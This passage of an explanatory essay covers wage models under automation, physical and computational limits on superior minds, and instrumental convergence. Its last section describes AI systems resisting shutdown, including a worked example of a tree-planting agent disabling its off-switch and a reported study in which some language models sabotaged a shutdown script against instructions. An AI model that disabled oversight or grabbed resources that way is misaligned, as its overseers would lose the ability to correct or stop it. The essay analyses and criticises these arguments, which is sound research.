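Natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, and their share is not rising noticeably. In the same model, with a share of 5 per cent, wages keep rising as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20, a value at which the two are very nearly interchangeable. Near that value, a small difference in elasticity therefore determines whether wages grow without limit or vanish, and nobody can measure such a difference for machines that do not yet exist.

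Wages can also fall without any shortage of land, if investors who would have bought tools for workers buy robots instead. Suppose equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that still employs people. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, wages then rise only if that part's productivity grows more than half as fast as the efficiency of robots. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that human wages would also crash if AI workers multiplied much faster than factories, roads and other physical capital, because each worker would have less to work with. The crash might be temporary, since AI workers could also build factories, but people who live on wages could not support themselves for long in the meantime.

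The table compares the main cases. Trammell and Korinek's all assume that new technology goes into machines.

| Source | Condition | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Anyone can copy a mind cheaply | Fall to near the cost of running a copy |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines can do every task | Collapse to what a machine earns |
| Korinek and Suh | A thick enough tail of tasks remains | Rise for ever |
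| Restrepo | Machines can do all work, and only labour and computing power are scarce | Level off at the value of the computing power that would replace a worker |
| Trammell and Korinek | Imperfect substitutes, land not scarce | Rise faster and faster |
| Trammell and Korinek | Perfect substitutes, land not scarce | Level off |
| Trammell and Korinek | Perfect substitutes, land scarce | Fall towards zero |

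In Restrepo's model and in all three of Trammell and Korinek's cases, labour's share of income falls towards zero, even where wages rise sharply, because income from machines grows faster. A falling labour share therefore does not show that workers are getting poorer.

Past data cannot show which row applies. Korinek and Suh chose numbers for their model that fit the economy so far, and got low wages after full automation. Trammell and Korinek point out that other numbers fit the same data equally well and imply different wages. The data cover only what people and machines have produced together, so they cannot show how a person would compare with a machine that did the whole job.

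#### Work that people want people to do

The models also differ over work in which customers care whether a person does it. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks who would deny a sick child a far better diagnosis in order to see a human doctor. He is probably right about diagnosis, where parents care about the result, but he is less convincing about sport, since spectators still follow chess between people even though free programs can beat both players.

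Trammell and Korinek mention other work that might remain human, such as childcare, the arts, religious services and the supervision of AI. They also note that spending on horses has never approached zero, although motor vehicles replaced them for most purposes long ago. But they do not think economic theory can be used to predict the relative price of such old-fashioned services. A few thousand chess professionals can earn a living from their audience, but whether several billion people could live by entertaining and caring for each other depends mostly on how much of their income the owners of machines would want to spend on these services.

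### Nordhaus's tests and later figures

In 2021, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that machines were starting to drive growth by themselves. If they were, employers would find it easier to replace people with machines, growth would speed up, computers' share of all capital would rise quickly, and more income would go to the owners of capital. The table gives his results as Trammell and Korinek summarise them, with later figures.

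| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and capital become substitutes | Still complements | No change up to 2025 |
| Growth speeds up | Not rising | No change up to 2025 |
| Information technology's share of capital soars | Not soaring | Spending on such equipment was under 2 per cent of US output in 2024 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Modest rises, with other likely causes | US labour share about 60 per cent in 2026 |

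The entries up to 2025 come from unpublished work by one of the two authors, who repeated Nordhaus's analysis with newer data. The spending figure, about $0.5 trillion out of $29 trillion, is two years old, and investment in AI has grown a great deal since. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that language models had so far brought only modest productivity gains.

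The 60 per cent comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. They describe AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted so far, although people now use it much more. They say this could mean either that the effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun.

Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. Output is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI if change is modest, 8.3 per cent higher if it is substantial, and 32 per cent higher if it is extreme. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, but wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 per cent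 higher. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and leave out rapid progress in robots, which would threaten the wage gains outside cognitive work.

In the extreme scenario, the economy in 2030 is 32 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If that share would have stayed at 60 per cent without AI, total labour income is about 1 per cent lower than it would have been (45 per cent of 132 is 59.4, compared with 60 per cent of 100), and income from capital is about 82 per cent higher.

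Nordhaus's tests are better evidence that such a change has not yet happened than that it is far away. In all three scenarios, almost all of the effect comes after 2027, so the 2025 figures would be much the same. Trammell and Korinek likewise argue that an explosion that begins in AI research might give little warning in ordinary economic data. AI companies could automate much of their own work, as some report doing, with little change in the national accounts.

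### Which rules the models keep

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor noted that, over the long run, output per person grew at a roughly constant rate and labour received a roughly constant share of output. Later economists built much of growth theory around these two facts. Both are rules fitted to past data, and both fail in most models of full automation. Lucas's argument applies here because both rules depended on firms needing people for work that machines could not do.

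The rule that rising wages encourage firms to replace workers with machines holds up much better. Trammell and Korinek credit Hanson and others with seeing that it applies even to machines that can do everything. If such a machine always cost $100 an hour, no firm would use it for a job that pays $30. But if wages rose by 2 per cent a year, they would pass $100 after about 61 years, and firms would start to use the machine. Full automation would therefore arrive eventually even without much progress in AI, provided that wages kept rising and the machine was possible at some price.

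The models also assume that computing power is scarce. Restrepo's surgeon earns $40 only because the computing power that could replace her has other uses. If computing power were unlimited, saving it would be worth nothing. The assumption seems safe for a long time, because chips and power stations take resources to build, and any limited resource that people or machines use will have a price.

The assumption that households own capital is less secure. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it gets richer even when wages collapse. Real households own very different amounts. For those with no savings, the outcome would depend on whether governments shared out the income from machines. Restrepo mentions that they could do this by paying a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land.

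Both ways require a government that can still tax the owners of the machines, or own some machines itself. The models assume that the law works, so workers receive what they add to output and owners receive the rent on what they own. A company or an AI system that could take land, chips and electricity without paying would have no reason to offer anyone the wages in these models. Economics alone cannot rule this out, because it depends on such a system's goals and on who could stop it.

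## Limits set by physics and computation, and goals most agents would share

The laws of physics and the theorems of mathematics have the best claim to hold whoever is doing the thinking, because they need no enforcement. Property rights and contracts bind a company or an AI system only while somebody can enforce them. Several writers add that agents with very different aims would want some of the same things, but this rule about motives is much less secure.

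### Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, argued that computers must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever they lose information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible starting states then lead to the same final state. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the basic laws of motion never merge two states like this, so the lost information has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

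energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule, enough at that limit to erase 350 billion billion bits.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's limit with a one-bit memory made from one tiny particle that could sit in either of two wells. When they erased the bit slowly, the average heat released settled at that limit. Faster erasure releases more heat. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that any computation completed in finite time must use more than the minimum energy.

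The limit applies only to erasing information. Turning every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0 loses nothing, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in such reversible steps. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving an electric charge without erasing known information gave off much less heat than Landauer's value. That value also assumes that the memory's two states are alike. If they differ, erasing a bit can take less work on average, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). But every real computer makes errors, and Lloyd notes that correcting them requires erasing bits. A superhuman engineer could therefore reduce the heat enormously but probably not to zero.

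### Lloyd's bound for a one-kilogram computer

Lloyd calculated how fast a computer weighing one kilogram could possibly run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a certain minimum time to change into a clearly different state, so the number of operations per second is at most

2E / (π × ħ)

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules if all its mass counts as energy, which gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise the total, because each of them then runs more slowly.

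The memory of such a computer would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at about a billion degrees, and correcting its errors could take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd wrote that there was no guarantee anyone would ever reach the limit. For ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, he estimated about 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the main bound a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. The true limit may therefore be far below Lloyd's, but it could be higher only if quantum mechanics or relativity were wrong.

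### How far current chips are from the limits

NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre of its Vera Rubin chips can do up to 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit operations per second in training, or 1.4 × 10^13 per joule. Each operation therefore uses about 25 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. But an operation involves many transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, assume that a very efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors per operation. On that assumption, current chips would use between 8,000 and 800,000 times the minimum per switch, which falls within the range of a thousand to a million in *Photons = Tokens* (2026). Such comparisons are rough, as Sharma (2026) warns in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, because an arithmetic operation is not the same as erasing a bit.

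| Limit | What it assumes | Room above current hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Chips still lose their stored energy at every switch | A few hundred times as many operations per joule |
| Landauer | The computer erases information at room temperature | 8,000 to 800,000 times less energy per switch |
| Lloyd, ordinary matter | One bit on each atomic nucleus | One kilogram does 7 × 10^18 times as much as the data centre |
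| Lloyd, main bound | All the mass is available as energy | One kilogram does 4 × 10^29 times as much |

Ho and colleagues put the first limit at about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip in 2023. They report that the efficiency of such chips doubles every 2.7 years, a pace that would reach the limit around 2044. Their estimate of the limit could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which would move the date by about six years. It also excludes reversible computing and other new kinds of hardware, so the limit would no longer apply if engineers switched to one of them.

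The other limits permit almost any change people have imagined. Sharma estimates that the world's whole energy supply, powering 2026 hardware, could support as much computing as about two billion human brains. The figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it measures computing power, not intelligence. But data centres used only about 0.24 per cent of that energy in 2024, so the supply could support far more computing than it does now.

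Even loose limits rule out long periods of exponential growth. Lloyd himself called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". If a one-kilogram computer were already as fast as NVIDIA's data centre and doubled in speed every year, it would reach Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter after 63 years and his main bound, which is more than fifty billion times higher, after 98. Faster growth would end sooner. These limits are therefore a poor guide to the next ten years, but they are a good reason to reject any forecast that extends a steady doubling for several centuries.

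### Waiting for signals and experiments

A faster mind would notice some limits more than people do. The table shows how long several events would seem to a mind thinking a thousand times faster than a person, and to one thinking a million times faster, like the prisoner Vinge imagined.

| Event | Actual time | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light travels the length of the Earth's diameter | 0.042 seconds | 42 seconds | 12 hours |
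| Light reaches the Moon and returns | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| A short experiment | 1 week | 19 years | 19,000 years |
| A long AI training run | 3 months | 250 years | 250,000 years |
| A medical trial | 10 years | 10,000 years | 10 million years |

If the faster of these minds sent a question to a copy of itself on the other side of the world, it would experience a wait of at least a day for the answer. A mind that spanned the planet therefore could not think as a single unit at that speed, and its parts would have to work alone for long periods. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to share memories over very fast connections, but sending more data at once does not make it arrive sooner, so distance would still help to keep such minds separate. The same problem already affects chip design, since light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100.

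Experiments are a more serious obstacle. Suppose a biology project takes a year, with nine months of planning and analysis and three months of waiting for cells to grow. A mind a million times faster would do the nine months of thinking in 24 seconds, but the cells would still take three months, so the project would finish only four times faster. A mathematician's project has no such wait and could finish almost a million times faster. After fast minds arrived, mathematics and some kinds of software would probably advance far more quickly than medicine or farming.

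Vinge guessed that a mind that was merely fast would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. If so, it would have to sleep for a long time or leave a successor to see the result of even a month-long experiment.

Fast minds could reduce the waiting by running thousands of experiments at once, learning more from old data, or replacing some experiments with simulations. These methods would help a great deal when the experiments don't depend on each other, but less when each result determines what to try next or when nobody knows enough to write an accurate simulation. To find out whether a drug makes people live ten years longer, for example, researchers could look for an early sign in the blood instead of waiting. But they would first have to show that the sign predicts a longer life, and that could take years. The time a given experiment takes is a firm limit, but people may believe progress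 requires that experiment only because of the methods they have now.

### Problems that no program can solve

Some limits would remain even if computers were infinitely fast. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a second program that applies H to its own code, then runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H would be wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

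Henry Rice proved that nearly every general question about what programs compute is undecidable, meaning that no method can answer it correctly for every program. An AI system that designed its own successor, however intelligent it was, could therefore have no test that correctly sorted all possible successors into safe and unsafe ones. Proofs about particular programs are still possible. A program that prints one word and stops is easy to check, and engineers can choose designs that they know how to verify.

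The proof also applies only to machines that can compute exactly what ordinary computers can. Most computer scientists think this includes every machine anyone could build, even a quantum computer, which may be faster but cannot solve undecidable problems. This belief about physics is well supported but has not been proved mathematically.

### Problems that seem hard for any method

Other problems are solvable in principle but may take far too long. A school might need a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once and every class has a room. Checking a finished timetable is quick, but in the worst cases every known method of finding one takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the school. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose answers can be checked quickly NP, and the class of problems that can be solved quickly P. Nearly all believe that P and NP are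 different, but nobody has proved it. A superhuman mathematician could conceivably show that they are the same.

If the usual belief is right, faster machines would help little in the worst cases. Suppose each extra class doubles the work of finding a timetable. A computer a million times faster could then handle only about 20 more classes in the same time. Even going from NVIDIA's data centre to Lloyd's bound would add about 98 classes.

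Researchers have proved that the time needed to solve some problems grows exponentially with their size. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed this in 1981 for perfect play in a version of chess on larger and larger boards. But an engine can beat every person without playing perfectly. Difficult problems also often have easier cases. The best-known example is finding the shortest route through a set of points. This problem belongs to the same group as timetabling, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. These limits would keep a superior mind from solving every problem perfectly, but not from doing far better than people.

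Some conjectures about which problems are hard also depend on the type of machine. Finding the prime factors of a very large number seems to be hard for ordinary computers, and much encryption has relied on this. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer do it quickly. A forecaster who assumes that a superhuman mind could never break a particular code is therefore relying on a conjecture, sometimes one that applies only to today's hardware.

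### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even perfect reasoning from slightly imperfect data eventually leads to bad predictions. Suppose a weather service measures temperatures to within 0.1 degrees, errors double every day, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. The forecast then lasts five days, and each extra day requires twice the precision, whoever makes the forecast. A fifteen-day forecast would require measurements about a thousand times more precise, to within 0.0001 degrees, and a thirty-five-day forecast would require measurements accurate to within a ten-billionth of a degree.

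Mathematicians have proved that some simple sets of equations are chaotic, including the ones the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used to make chaos famous. The evidence that the real atmosphere is chaotic comes mostly from computer models. Lorenz also argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by less than the one before, and day-to-day forecasts might never reach beyond a few weeks. This seems likely, but it has not been proved for the real atmosphere.

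Chaos limits the prediction of details more than it limits knowledge or power. It is safe to predict that July in Paris ten years from now will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular July day. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it corrects each error as it arises. A superior mind that could observe events constantly and intervene quickly might likewise control many systems that it could not predict.

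### Goals that most agents would share

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that people could predict some of what a superior mind would want without knowing its purpose. Whether a system is meant to plant trees or prove theorems, it will achieve more with more energy and computers, and nothing if somebody switches it off. He therefore expected sufficiently advanced systems to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from changing. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gave a similar list and called the idea instrumental convergence, because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

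Suppose a system's only goal is to plant as many trees as possible. It expects to plant 90 if it keeps running and none if its owners switch it off. Disabling the switch would take the time needed to plant one tree, but the system would then be certain to plant 89. If the chance of being switched off is above 1 in 90, it would plant more trees on average by disabling the switch, so its goal gives it a reason to do so even if it has no fear of death.

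However, the result depends on the circumstances. If there were a one-in-five chance that the owners would notice the sabotage and shut the system down, disabling the switch would be worthwhile only if the original risk was above 21 per cent. If the owners had also taught the system to count sabotage as worse than planting no trees, disabling the switch might never be worthwhile.

#### What Turner and colleagues proved

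Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always chooses the best possible plan. In the simplest kind of example, it can either let itself be switched off or stay on and settle in one of three other states, and all four states are permanent. If the four rewards are drawn at random from the same range, staying on is best three-quarters of the time. With 99 other states instead of three, staying on is best 99 per cent of the time.

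The general theorem applies to environments with a certain symmetry, where one option keeps open every possibility that another does, or an equivalent one, plus others. In these environments, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent that cares enough about the distant future does best by choosing the option that keeps more possibilities open. Turner and colleagues treat this as a form of seeking power.

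The mathematics is sound, but "most" refers to a count of possible rewards, not the systems companies are likely to build. Most possible arrangements of a library's books are jumbled, but that is no reason to expect a jumble when a librarian arranges them. Training and testing select goals too, though less reliably. The theorem also assumes perfect planning, which no trained system achieves.

#### Recent criticism from philosophers

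In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad argues more broadly that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents would seek power in a way that disempowers humanity. Keeping options open may be harmless. For example, a traveller who buys a refundable ticket has more options without taking anything from anyone else.

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping present desires and having more choices later. He did not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

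In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. They argue that changing a goal is not irrational, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so never fails to pursue a goal it has. They may be right about rationality, but this seems less important for predicting what a system will do. A system that compares plans by how many trees they produce will still give a low score to any plan in which it stops caring about trees, whether or not choosing that plan would be irrational.

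#### A rule or a tendency

Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that would be present unless designers counteracted them. His first example was a chess-playing robot, which he thought would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources unless its makers took special care. Great ability alone is not enough to produce these drives. Stockfish has been stronger than any person for years, but it doesn't resist being switched off or try to acquire resources, because it only compares moves on a board and has no plans about the computer it runs on.

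Language models that carry out tasks in the world are closer to what he had in mind. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave several models a simple task and warned them that a script would switch them off before they had finished. Some models sometimes sabotaged the script, even when they were instructed not to interfere. The frequency varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions. This shows that the behaviour can arise without anyone intending it, but not why. A model might have learned to remove obstacles to finishing a task without valuing its own survival.

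Competition could produce the same result without any planning. If many AI systems competed for chips, those that obtained more would run more copies of themselves, and eventually most of the systems in use would be good at obtaining chips. But as long as people controlled the chips, they would influence which systems survived, as farmers have bred cattle to be docile.

So the shared goals seem to be a tendency that holds under certain conditions, rather than a rule like Landauer's. Any mind will need energy, since that follows from physics. Whether it will try to get more than its owners allow depends on how far ahead it plans, how much it cares about results in the outside world, whether it could succeed, and what its training has taught it to avoid. An assistant that answers one question and then stops meets few of these conditions, while an automated researcher with its own budget and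 a year to reach a target would meet more.
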